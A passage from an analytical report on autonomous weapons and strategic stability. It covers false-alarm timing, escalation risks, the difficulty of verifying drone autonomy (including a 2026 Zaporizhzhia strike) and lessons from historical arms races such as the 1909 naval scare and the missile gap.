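| Time available | False alarms still unresolved | Chance that an unresolved alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5% | 69% |
| 10 minutes | 37% | 23% |
| 1 minute | 90% | 11% |

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) put the flight time of ballistic missiles at 10 to 30 minutes and argue that this interval let people on both sides of the Cold War double-check alarms that turned out to be false. If the time needed to resolve a false alarm is exponentially distributed with a mean of about 10 minutes, and a government always fires when its time runs out, cutting the time from 30 minutes to one would cause about 18 times as many mistaken attacks. The exponential assumption may even understate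 the danger of the short deadline, because it implies that some false alarms are resolved within a minute, which is impossible if every check starts with a two-minute telephone call.

Yet a government using Schelling's thresholds of 57% and 25% would not fire after one minute, because it would put the chance of a real attack at only 11%. After 30 minutes without an explanation, the chance would be 69%, and it would fire. Speed therefore does the most harm where firing by mistake seems much less harmful than waiting by mistake. This is unlikely to be true of a nuclear launch, but it could easily be true of a drone fleet. If losing the whole fleet is 20 times as bad as shooting down some harmless drones, the threshold is 1/21, or just under 5%. A commander with one minute would then set the software to fire on almost every alarm. That might make sense for protecting the fleet and still start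 a war that is far worse for the country than losing the fleet.

Automation could also give people more time. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expected machine speed and automation bias to raise the risk of unintended escalation, but thought that well-used autonomy in nuclear operations could make accidents rarer and give leaders longer to decide. Horowitz argued in 2026 that leaders would be under less pressure to rely on snap judgements if software recognised a missile launch sooner. In the example, adding four minutes to the ten-minute deadline would cut the unresolved share from 37% to 25%, while halving the average checking time instead would cut it to 14%.

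Faster weapons or more false alarms could easily cancel this gain. If faster weapons cut the deadline to five minutes, 61% of false alarms would be unresolved when it arrived. Warning software may also raise more false alarms, because nuclear attacks are too rare to train it on and its makers would have to use simulated ones. If the software gained four minutes but doubled the number of false alarms, about a third more of them would be unresolved at the deadline than without the software. Faster detection therefore helps only if warnings remain reliable and decision-makers keep the time it saves.

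### Attacks that threaten more than their targets

Extra checking does not help when the alarm is true. *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), by the political scientist Barry Posen, gives the best-known account of this problem, using a possible conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union. NATO submarines might have gone north to protect Atlantic shipping and sunk Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. NATO aircraft might have cleared a path to their targets by bombing radars that were also part of the Soviet warning system against nuclear attack. Even if NATO intended only to win the conventional war, Soviet leaders would have seen their ability to retaliate shrinking and might have decided to use their nuclear weapons while they still could.

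Posen thought several ordinary features of war made this more likely: military organisations tend to prefer offensive plans, commanders have poor information once fighting starts, and each side finds it hard to imagine that its own actions look threatening. The last is the security dilemma operating within a war that has already begun. The Soviet officers in the example would have correctly reported that their submarines were missing and been unsure only of the reason.

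Altmann and Sauer's account of drone swarms fits this pattern. They describe groups of small, cheap drones that coordinate with each other and could damage antennas, sensors or air intakes, including those that nuclear forces depend on. They concede that an attacker might have little confidence of disarming a nuclear power this way, but they think the mere possibility would make rivals more nervous. Horowitz is generally less worried, but also accepts that a conventional war could endanger nuclear forces where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems.

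Autonomous weapons add a complication absent from Posen's examples. A NATO captain who sank a missile submarine could at least have reported it. If a swarm picked its own targets and lost contact with its base, the government that sent it might not know that the swarm had hit a nuclear warning radar, and could not quickly apologise or explain.

### Whether careful organisations can prevent accidents

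In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts affect each other in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee, which he called interactive complexity. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that nobody can stop a failure from spreading. A nuclear power station has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a muddle in one department rarely stops the others from working. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way such a system works, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help much, because each device is another part that can interact with the others.

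Another group of researchers studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that seemed to run dangerous technology with very few accidents. They credited backup equipment, constant training, a habit of learning from small errors, and leaders who put safety first. If they are right, a disciplined military could operate autonomous weapons safely despite their complexity.

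The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He judged that the close calls fitted Perrow's theory better. He also thought organisations learned less than the optimists supposed, because people who fear blame have reasons to hide mistakes or attribute them to a single careless operator. But no accident led to nuclear war, which the optimists can cite as evidence for their theory. It is hard to say how many close calls would refute either theory, since Perrow predicted accidents without saying how often they would happen.

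Horowitz observes that the dispute affects what to expect from AI in nuclear forces. People who think luck was the main reason the Cold War did not become open war will see any added complexity as dangerous, while those who credit planning and training will think the risks more manageable.

Even the optimistic theory does not fully cover battles between autonomous weapons. Altmann and Sauer imagine two hostile swarms close together during a crisis. The software on each side has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, and might mistake the glint of the sun for a rocket flame. Each side can test its own swarm but not how it will interact with the other, because neither government will share its real software. Together the swarms form one tightly coupled system that no single organisation runs. The habits that keep an aircraft carrier safe depend on a crew that can practise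 with the whole ship and correct what goes wrong, and the combined swarms have no equivalent of that crew.

Altmann and Sauer compare such encounters with events in commerce. In 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon booksellers reacted to each other until they had raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. In May 2010 automated trading contributed to a sudden crash on the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange had "circuit breakers" that suspended trading for everybody, but no authority can impose a similar halt on two hostile armed forces.

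These cases show that programs which work properly alone can go badly wrong together, but not how often this happens, because Altmann and Sauer chose examples of failure and many other programs interact every day without incident. A runaway exchange of fire between drones would also not be a war until governments responded. If the swarms fought for ten seconds over open sea and then ran out of ammunition, leaders could still take a day to decide what to do. The scenario is more worrying where the fighting could spread to crewed ships or to land before anyone intervened.

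### Pressure to hand over control

Altmann and Sauer argue that militaries will face pressure to remove people from decisions to use weapons, because a rival's machine may act in the time a person takes to receive information, think and send a command. In 2016 Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defence, said that the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only where events moved faster than human reactions, as in electronic warfare. He conceded that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. If each state is better off delegating whatever its rival does, two states that would both rather keep people in control face a prisoner's dilemma.

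GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarizes a talk on his 2019 article, which examined arms races and deterrence through two features of autonomous weapons, greater speed and reduced human control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports his further remark that machine speed may bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory. A government that expects to lose within hours may want its nuclear forces ready to fire at the first warning, or may let local commanders decide whether to use them.

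His 2026 article gives more weight to reasons for restraint. Militaries want weapons that work, which gives them a reason to avoid those with serious safety flaws. Leaders also dislike having their choices restricted during a war. The American government's 2022 nuclear policy committed it to keeping a person involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The air force general in charge of American bombers wanted a crew aboard the B-21, partly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Militaries can even be too cautious. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well, and the delay in adopting them probably hurt the Union army.

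Altmann and Sauer partly agree, noting that the risk of machines destroying their own side's forces at high speed gives commanders a reason to keep people involved. But commanders who want weapons that work will not always prefer human control. If waiting for a person to act would mean losing the fleet, a commander may conclude that the autonomous version works better. Testing might confirm this, because it can show whether a weapon hits its targets but not how a frightened foreign government would respond.

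Horowitz's strongest examples concern nuclear weapons, while Altmann and Sauer write mostly about conventional ones. A country could keep people in charge of every nuclear decision and still let drones defend a fleet on their own. Horowitz seems to accept that the two cases differ, since in the NTI remarks he saw "some risk" in automating early warning but a potentially "large risk" to crisis stability from conventional uses of autonomy.

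Some nuclear systems are also exceptions. Most accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system describe a partly automatic arrangement for ordering retaliation if the leadership stopped responding, although experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it. Russia has since announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Horowitz suggests that autocrats may be especially tempted by automation, since a machine will not disobey an order or join a coup.

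Schelling described a further reason to give up control. In brinkmanship, a state deliberately creates a risk of war that it cannot fully manage, hoping that its rival will back down. He imagined a box with a roulette wheel inside that might start a total war on any day until the rival gave in. The more automatic the box, the less the rival would gain by testing its owner's nerve. Autonomous weapons could serve a similar purpose if their owner could not recall them. However, the box works only if the rival believes that nobody can switch it off. A government would have trouble proving this about its software, and a rival that doubted it might keep advancing.

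Horowitz thinks the pace of progress matters too. Militaries will probably not deploy software that is obviously poor, and very good software will cause fewer accidents. He thinks the danger is greatest in between, when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy systems that still have serious faults. Overconfidence, including automation bias, would then make users less likely to catch those faults.

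### Confidence in the ability to retaliate

Horowitz considers second-strike capability more important than any of this for nuclear powers. A government that is sure it could retaliate after an attack has little reason to risk automating its response, but one that has doubts, perhaps North Korea's or Pakistan's, may be more tempted. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect automated nuclear decisions to appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

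In Schelling's example, suppose that better-protected forces raise a state's payoff for being struck first from 0 to 2, while the payoff for striking first stays at 6. Waiting when the rival attacks then lowers the state's payoff by 1 instead of 3, so it should attack only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 80%, up from 57%. The rival also has less to gain by attacking and less reason to fear being attacked.

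Better surveillance could reverse this. Drones and sensor networks might track the mobile launchers and submarines that states rely on for retaliation. Horowitz doubts that they could track them well enough for a disarming strike. An attacker would have to find many launchers at once, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. Tracking submarines would take huge numbers of underwater sensors and much better batteries. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argued in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that states could also use AI to conceal their forces and deceive enemy sensors, for example with decoys that mislead an enemy's software. Fearon, in a chapter that Rendall and colleagues cite, similarly expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

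Together these arguments make a reliable disarming strike look unlikely, but a state's behaviour depends on whether it believes its forces would survive. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis. Decoys that keep a rival from finding a state's missiles may also keep it from counting them, which brings back the fears about hidden arming.

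Countries without nuclear weapons cannot rely on this kind of protection. Altmann and Sauer expect swarms to make surprise attacks more attractive, because swarms are cheap and hard to defend against, and put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk. They predict escalation between machines only in conflicts where both sides have such weapons. If each side could destroy most of the other's fleet in the first few minutes, the payoff for striking first would be nearer to 9 than to 6. But small drones scattered across a country may be much harder to destroy in one blow than aircraft at a few airfields, in which case neither side would need to hurry.

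## What can and cannot be observed in an autonomous weapon

Most weapons are visible in some ways and hidden in others, though formal models usually treat a rival's weapons as either visible or hidden. A government worried about a rival's force wants to know how many weapons there are, what they can do, who or what decides to fire them, whether they have improved, and how quickly the rival could get more. The table compares missile silos, tanks and drones on these points, for an outsider who has satellites and spies but no right to inspect.

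| | Missile silos | Tanks | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many are there? | Easy to count, because silos stay where they are | Harder, because tanks move and fit under a roof | Possible for large drones, very hard for small ones |
| What can they do? | Flight tests reveal the range, but the nose cone hides the warheads | Gun and armour are visible, crew skill mostly is not | Size and weapon mounts are visible, the software's abilities are not |
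| Who or what decides to fire? | Normally people, though the launch rules are secret | The crew inside | A distant pilot or the drone itself, and both look the same |
| Would an upgrade show? | Usually, since a new missile needs flight tests | A new gun would, better training might | A new airframe would, new software would not |
| How fast could the force grow? | Over years, with visible digging | Over months or years, at known factories | Quickly for small airframes, and almost at once for software |

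Silos are the easiest of the three to watch. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was putting its long-range missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets still took off from large, well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, found in declassified intelligence estimates that American analysts could soon easily tell the missiles from the space rockets. In the late 1950s, without satellite photographs, American analysts had greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles.

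Tanks are easy to recognize but can be hidden, so the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe sent inspectors to check the numbers. Altmann (2024) notes in *Verification Is Possible* that European states also agreed to exchange photographs of their weapons and, for tanks, the calibre of the main gun and the unladen weight. Those figures reveal a good deal about a tank, but a drone's wingspan and payload reveal very little about how it picks targets.

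Small drones are hard even to count, because many look the same as civilian models and they are built in large numbers. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) reports that Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million.

### Why software changes the answers

Altmann points out that the same drone can attack under remote control or on its own, and that only the control software differs. In some designs that difference is very small. According to UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*, the Ukrainian company TAF Industries fits an existing drone with a module that finds, recognises and tracks targets. A person stays in charge only because the pilot must confirm the attack, after which the drone homes in by itself even if it loses contact. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) warned that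 making such a weapon fully autonomous could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

The American air force wants to be able to change the software easily on its newest drones, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. One of them, the YFQ-44A, took off on 24 February 2026 running autonomy software from Shield AI and switched to a different program in flight, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reports. A rival comparing photographs of the aircraft from before and after the flight would have seen no difference. The public knows about the switch because an air force colonel mentioned it at a conference.

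The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes a government-owned software architecture that aircraft from different makers will share. The air force says it wants to put the best algorithms quickly on any compatible aircraft, whoever wrote them (Military Times, 2026). Air Force Materiel Command announced in June 2026 that six companies would compete to supply the software. In July it announced that a YFQ-44A had fired a missile at a simulated target, and stressed that people kept oversight of the weapon's release. Foreign observers might be able to confirm the launch, but they have to rely on the air force's word about the oversight.

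A software update could alter the military balance. Suppose that a state has 1,000 drones and 200 pilots, and that each pilot can fly one drone at a time. The state can attack with 200 drones at once. If new software lets each pilot supervise five drones, the state can attack with all 1,000 without building any more. The number of drones still limits the size of the attack, but a neighbour that cannot see the software has to prepare for some number between 200 and 1,000, and a cautious neighbour will prepare for 1,000. If the state can still fly only 200, its government will see those preparations as excessive and perhaps threatening.

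Smaller jumps of this kind already happen without autonomy. Interfax-Ukraine's *Wild Hornets updates Hornet Vision system* reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that an update to its control stations lets 25 crews, up from nine, fly drones in the same area without interference. The company says existing ground stations can take the update without new core equipment.

Software is also easier to copy than skill. Training a second tank crew costs about as much as training the first. A recognition program may be expensive to develop, but copying it to another drone costs almost nothing if the drone already has a suitable camera and computer. Older drones need new parts, which slows the process, but the parts are cheap and fit inside the drone. In 2025 the company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with about 33,000 kits, each with a tiny computer, a camera and a radio, to turn hand-flown drones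 into AI-guided ones. VietTimes' *Mỹ-Đức cung cấp 33.000 “bộ não AI”*, citing the *Financial Times*, gives the contract's value as $50 million, or about $1,500 a kit.

Even the owner of an autonomous weapon may not know how well its software works. Image-recognition programs learn from examples and can fail on scenes unlike those examples. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Autonomy in weapons systems* adds that people can manipulate such programs very easily.

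Testing provides only limited evidence of how an autonomous weapon will behave. Suppose a military shows its software 100 harmless scenes and it never fires. A program that fires by mistake in 3% of such scenes would still pass this test about 5% of the time, since 0.97 to the power of 100 is about 0.05. The test therefore cannot confidently rule out an error rate of nearly 3%, which would mean about 30 mistakes if 1,000 drones each met one harmless scene. This estimate holds only if the test scenes resemble the battlefield, and the enemy will try to create conditions that the tests did not cover. A government could therefore be wrong even when it honestly assures its neighbour that its drones will not fire at fishing boats.

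### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation published on 24 August, says that Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators believed the drones were fully autonomous.

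In their account, an operator programmed the drone, a mass-produced Molniya, to fly to the petrol station. It could use stored images of the ground to stay on course. Near the station, its software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, chose the final target. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone never reached that target because it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

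The evidence for autonomy came in several parts, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna for an operator, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | Nobody was steering by radio | The drone could have been flying to a fixed point, as many cruise missiles do |
| A Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer | The drone could run image-recognition software | A drone that attacks only what a pilot has chosen might carry the same computer |
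| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could find its way without a pilot | How it would choose a target |
| Code listing the kinds of object to attack | The software could choose a target | Whether it did so on this flight |

Kallenborn had proposed similar tests the year before. He considers the inability to receive remote commands strong evidence that a weapon is autonomous, and the lack of an AI chip strong evidence that it is not, though finding a chip proves little. Investigators would also have to rule out a fibre-optic cable, because a pilot can steer a drone through one without a radio signal.

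The code matters most because it is the only evidence linking the drone to target selection. However, the account of it comes from Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, but the photographs showed computers in two other, largely intact drones. Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Because that drone hit a wall, the place where it exploded cannot confirm the Ukrainian account that it had already selected a target.

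Autonomous targeting is still the most likely explanation, because the missing radio link and the code are both evidence for it. But "fully autonomous" may overstate the machine's role, since a person had already chosen the petrol station. Drones that lock on to an object picked by an operator were in wide use before this attack. The new step was to let the operator pick only the place.

Experts learned all this by examining drones that Russia had already used. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukrainian investigators had found similar wreckage before the July attack. A satellite photograph of Molniya drones in a warehouse would not have shown which ones carried the computer, let alone what code it ran. The wreckage was informative largely because the Russians had not encrypted the data. Kallenborn warns that military drones may have strong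 encryption or destroy themselves. If these drones had done so, investigators would have learned only that they lacked an antenna and carried a computer that anyone can buy.

Other cases have been harder to establish. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing *New Scientist*, reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's statement that ten of its quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut two years earlier with instructions to destroy whatever they encountered. They killed two Russian soldiers. The public learned of the attack only when the manufacturer disclosed it. The facts in Libya are still disputed. A 2021 United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers there. The head of Turkey's defence industries denied that the drone had been used this way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology. Three years later,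 Altmann said only that early autonomous weapons may have been used in Libya.

### Military AI compared with other technologies

The Zaporizhzhia drones use a computer that Nvidia sells to students and start-ups. Vaynman and Volpe studied how this overlap between military and civilian technology affects arms control. They argue that nearly all technology has both uses, so the overlap alone cannot explain why states manage to limit some weapons but not others.

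Their explanation has two parts. The first is distinguishability, in their case how easily military uses of a technology can be told apart from civilian ones. This depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where and how they deploy it, and how quickly an owner could convert it from civilian to military use. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Technologies with many uses and a low unit cost tend to be highly integrated.

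States need more information to detect cheating when a technology is hard to distinguish. The same information reveals more secrets about other things if the technology is highly integrated. An inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's army, but an inspector in a drone factory may learn about many kinds of drone, including models that the agreement does not cover. Integration therefore worsens the trade-off between transparency and security. Technologies fall into four categories, depending on whether they are easy or hard to distinguish and whether their integration is high or low.

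| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles to agreement. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Inspections reveal too much, but states can often do without them or restrict them. Examples: warships, tanks |
| Hard to distinguish | States need intrusive inspections and may accept them. Example: nuclear technology | A "dead zone" where agreements usually fail. Examples: cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

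Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, which gave 29 cases because some changed category over time. Five cases fell in the dead zone. Only one of these, biotechnology, produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems.

The most informative cases are technologies whose military and civilian uses became easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. Once the missiles moved into silos, the United States stopped demanding inspections and the two sides reached agreements. Satellites became harder to distinguish from weapons. American officials thought in the 1960s that nobody could easily hide a bomb in orbit, so the 1967 Outer Space Treaty needed no inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could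 dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. The United States replied that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it, and three rounds of talks failed.

Poor relations between the superpowers could also explain that failure. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the talks had already stalled over what counted as a weapon when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The same governments had signed an agreement on missiles that June.

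Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone. Any sign of military purpose would probably lie deep in the source code, so inspectors would need access to the system's inner workings. AI is also likely to spread through armed forces and economies, and states will refuse access because even limited information could expose other weapons or commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe call the obstacles to controlling military AI "insurmountable" and suggest rules about behaviour instead, although violations of such rules can be detected only after the damage has happened.

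This forecast goes further than their evidence. Their 24 technologies exclude those that merely improve other weapons, and therefore exclude AI, which they call an "enabling technology". They say that most of the excluded technologies would fall in the dead zone, and that no agreement limits any of them. However, they attribute the absence of agreements partly to states having little to gain from restraint. If states never agree to limit military AI, that could also be the reason.

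Their categories also do not capture whether a person decides to fire, which is the hardest thing to see in an autonomous weapon and which an outsider cannot tell. The vehicle itself is easier to identify. Nobody would mistake the YFQ-44A for a civilian aircraft, and ICRAC observes that most uncrewed vehicles are easy to tell from crewed ones because they have no room for a crew. A limit on the number of large combat drones might therefore be much easier to verify than the dead zone implies. A ban on letting them choose targets would be about as hard to verify as Vaynman and Volpe expect, because an inspector who read the code would learn how the weapon recognises its targets, and so how to fool it. People in Zaporizhzhia have already put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, and they could probably do this better if they had the code.

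### What remains visible

Inspectors can learn the most from the airframe. Altmann lists bomb bays, machine guns and underwing attachment points for weapons as features they could look for. These would make a complete ban on armed drones fairly easy to verify, but he thinks it is too late for one because around 40 countries already own armed drones. Small drones, however, can pass as civilian. *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, from the NATO-affiliated air power study centre JAPCC, concludes that the military purpose of some uncrewed systems may become certain only once somebody uses them.

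Monitoring factories can give some warning of how fast a force could grow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that states could monitor the production of robots and their components and place inspectors in military factories. It describes this as quite feasible technically, but likely to meet political resistance and require states to give up some secrecy. Inspectors would also struggle to watch for a new kind of weapon if they did not know what it would look like.

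Chips are harder to track. The cheapest versions of Nvidia's Jetson Orin cost $249, and American export controls do not cover them as they cover the processors in data centres. Nvidia says it does not sell the modules in Russia and cannot track them after a sale. Ukrainian investigators have linked them to four families of Russian weapons. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* describes one module that came from a cruise missile and was marked as made in March 2025, long after Western countries had restricted exports to Russia. Such markings help investigators trace a supply route, but only after they have recovered the weapon.

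Large data centres are easy to find, but it is hard to tell what they are computing. Nuclear inspectors can tell power-station fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched the uranium is. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and prohibited computing leave no such physical traces to distinguish them. The software in a cheap drone may not even need a data centre to train it, because a program small enough to run on a $249 computer can probably be trained on equipment that many companies and universities own.

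Radio signals show that a drone is communicating with somebody, but not whether that person is choosing its targets. Behaviour can reveal more, and Altmann and Kallenborn both suggest looking for reactions too fast for a person, or for more independent groups of drones than a plausible number of operators could control. Kallenborn cautions that drones on pre-programmed routes can look similar from a distance, so observers would have to see the drones adapt to something unexpected. Most opportunities to see this come in combat.

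Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, argues that public demonstrations, such as a Chinese naval test of more than 50 drones, reduce uncertainty about how a state might use its weapons. But a government chooses what to demonstrate, and may leave out its best software or stage a display that works only under good conditions. Armed forces also have to train people to use autonomous weapons and write doctrine for them, which leaves evidence in manuals and budgets, but Kallenborn notes that this helps only as far as a state is open about it.

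An analyst could often use this evidence to estimate fairly well how many large drones a rival has, how far they can fly and whether the rival is interested in autonomy. This would help to calm an arms race, but it would help less in a crisis, when the urgent question is whether the drones near the border are currently set to wait for a person's order before attacking.

### How new the problem is

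States have always had to guess about important parts of each other's forces, including the skill of their crews. Meserole gives the example of the 1930s, when every major power knew roughly what aircraft, radar and mechanised artillery could do, but nobody knew how they would work in battle until Germany invaded Poland and France. The German advantage in 1940 lay largely in training, radio communication and how commanders used their tanks, none of which showed up in a count of weapons.

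Electronic warfare can also change the value of a force without changing its size. The United States gave Ukraine more than 500 Puma reconnaissance drones in 2023, but jamming later forced Ukraine to ground the entire fleet. A new Ukrainian radio system has since returned them to use with three times their original range, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine revives its grounded fleet of 500+ US-made Puma drones*. A rival counting the drones would have got the same number throughout. Air forces have long kept some radar and jamming settings unused in peacetime so that rivals cannot record them and prepare.

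The problem was more dangerous with nuclear weapons. One missile can carry several warheads under a nose cone that hides them. The American Tomahawk cruise missile came in nuclear and conventional versions that looked the same from outside, so a state under attack could not have told which was coming. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles also looked alike, but a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

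Outsiders could never see how well a force would fight, so much of what software hides differs only in degree from what was hidden before. Software makes the problem worse because improvements can spread faster. Better training reaches a tank army one crew at a time, often through exercises that outsiders can watch, while a software update can reach every drone in a day. There is a precedent for this speed in new jamming settings, which can spread almost as fast but are not used to select which people to kill.

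Shared faults are another difference of degree. Older weapons can share a manufacturing fault, but it usually stops them from working, while a fault in a shared program can make many drones fire at once. Suppose that each of 100 human crews has a 1% chance of mistaking a flash of sunlight for an attack and firing, independently of the others. On average one crew fires, and the chance that all 100 do is practically zero. If 100 drones run the same program and all see the same flash, there may instead be a 1% chance that all of them fire and a 99% chance that none does, which gives the same average. In practice the drones would see the flash from different angles, so their responses would not match perfectly. A rival would find it much harder to believe in an accident if 100 drones fired together than if one crew did.

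An inspector with enough access can count the warheads on a missile because they are physical objects. Verifying a weapon's autonomy is different in kind, since there may be no object to find. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent of the neutron reading used in nuclear inspections. Researchers who study what happens inside neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that experts in general would accept.

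Even a correct inspection of an autonomous weapon would also go out of date much faster than one of a missile. A state could add warheads to a missile after the inspectors left, but it would first need the warheads and the time and equipment to fit them. Altmann notes that a drone's owner could quickly upload software that attacks autonomously after an inspector had approved a version that does not. He thinks it is practically impossible to prove in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself unless inspectors can confirm that the program they checked is the one that later runs. He and Kallenborn therefore both propose checking attacks afterwards. This could expose a state that broke a ban, but its neighbour would still not know beforehand what the drones across the border would do.

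## The historical record of arms races and misjudged forces

In 1909 Britain committed to eight new battleships, largely because it feared that Germany was building faster than it admitted. Half a century later, American intelligence officials expected the Soviet Union to have well over a hundred long-range missiles ready to launch by mid-1961, but it had only four. Historians can now compare the secret estimates in both cases with the true numbers, and see how a government goes wrong when it sees only part of a rival's forces. A case where the rival really was an aggressor belongs beside them, because these two cannot show how often such fear is mistaken.

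### The British naval scare of 1909

Germany normally built warships to a public timetable that its parliament had passed into law. In the autumn of 1908 the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, heard that Germany had promised contracts for two dreadnoughts about six months early. Dreadnoughts were a new type of large warship that had made older battleships obsolete. According to the historian Matthew Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, the Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, but after this news it thought 17 likely and 21 possible. It expected Britain to have 18 by then, and Germany turned out to have 10.

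Most of the raw information was correct. Britain had no secret service until the end of 1909, so the Admiralty depended on newspapers, its naval attaché in Berlin and a few private informants. The most useful informant was Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms company Vickers. When a shipyard in Danzig refused to let him in, he walked out on the sea ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on the keel of a battleship, a month before its contract was due. He also reported that Krupp, which made the navy's guns and much of its armour, was buying about as much nickel for half a year as the main British arms firms together used in a full year. At the end of March 1909 Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German building programme, admitted that he had promised the two contracts early. He said he had done it to get a better price and still expected the ships 36 months after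 the official date.

The Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships Germany began early would be finished early. Its director of intelligence thought Germany could complete them in little more than two years, but German yards needed 36 to 40 months. A ship begun in November 1909 would have been ready by April 1912 if building took 29 months, but not before November 1912 if it took 36. British visitors had seen the excellent shipyards and gun factories, but not the constant design changes or how often a monopoly supplier delivered armour late.

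Britain had ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908. The 1909 budget provided for four, with four more if foreign building made them necessary. The navy minister, Reginald McKenna, confirmed the second four that July. According to *Shipbuilding naval policy* (1909) in Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, he also cited new Italian and Austrian programmes of four ships each, so the mistake about Germany explains only some of the increase.

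On 29 March 1909, the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed that the British and German navies exchange information on the progress of their shipbuilding through their attachés (Hansard, 1909). He thought that assurances the German navy passed through diplomats would never end the suspicion. The two governments never concluded such an agreement.

Even a perfect exchange of information might only have slowed British building, not ended the competition. Grey pointed out that Germany's published programme would eventually give it 33 dreadnoughts, and that Britain would have to build a stronger fleet whatever happened, with only the timing in doubt. Grey had also heard that many Germans feared a British attack, which he called "a most wild apprehension". Jervis described this failure to see how one's own intentions look to others.

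Some historians suspect that the Admiralty used weak evidence to frighten ministers into spending more. The chancellor, David Lloyd George, called the evidence "contractors' gossip" at the time. Seligmann replies that the officials believed what they said, and there is good evidence that they did. McKenna had made his name by cutting military spending and risked his career to reverse himself, and an internal navy document still treated the early contracts as fact four years later. But Seligmann also allows that officials who already distrusted Germany may have found in the reports what they expected to find.

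### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested a missile able to reach the United States, and within weeks it put the first satellites into orbit. In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that mass production had begun. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter released in 2011, reports that CIA analysts accepted this claim as fact. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the air force had forecast in late 1957 that there would be 500 Soviet missiles in 1960, while the CIA had forecast 100.

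Parkinson and Potter compare the launcher estimate that American agencies approved in February 1960, and the air force's dissenting figures, with the number that later analysis established.

| | Actual | Air force | Joint estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

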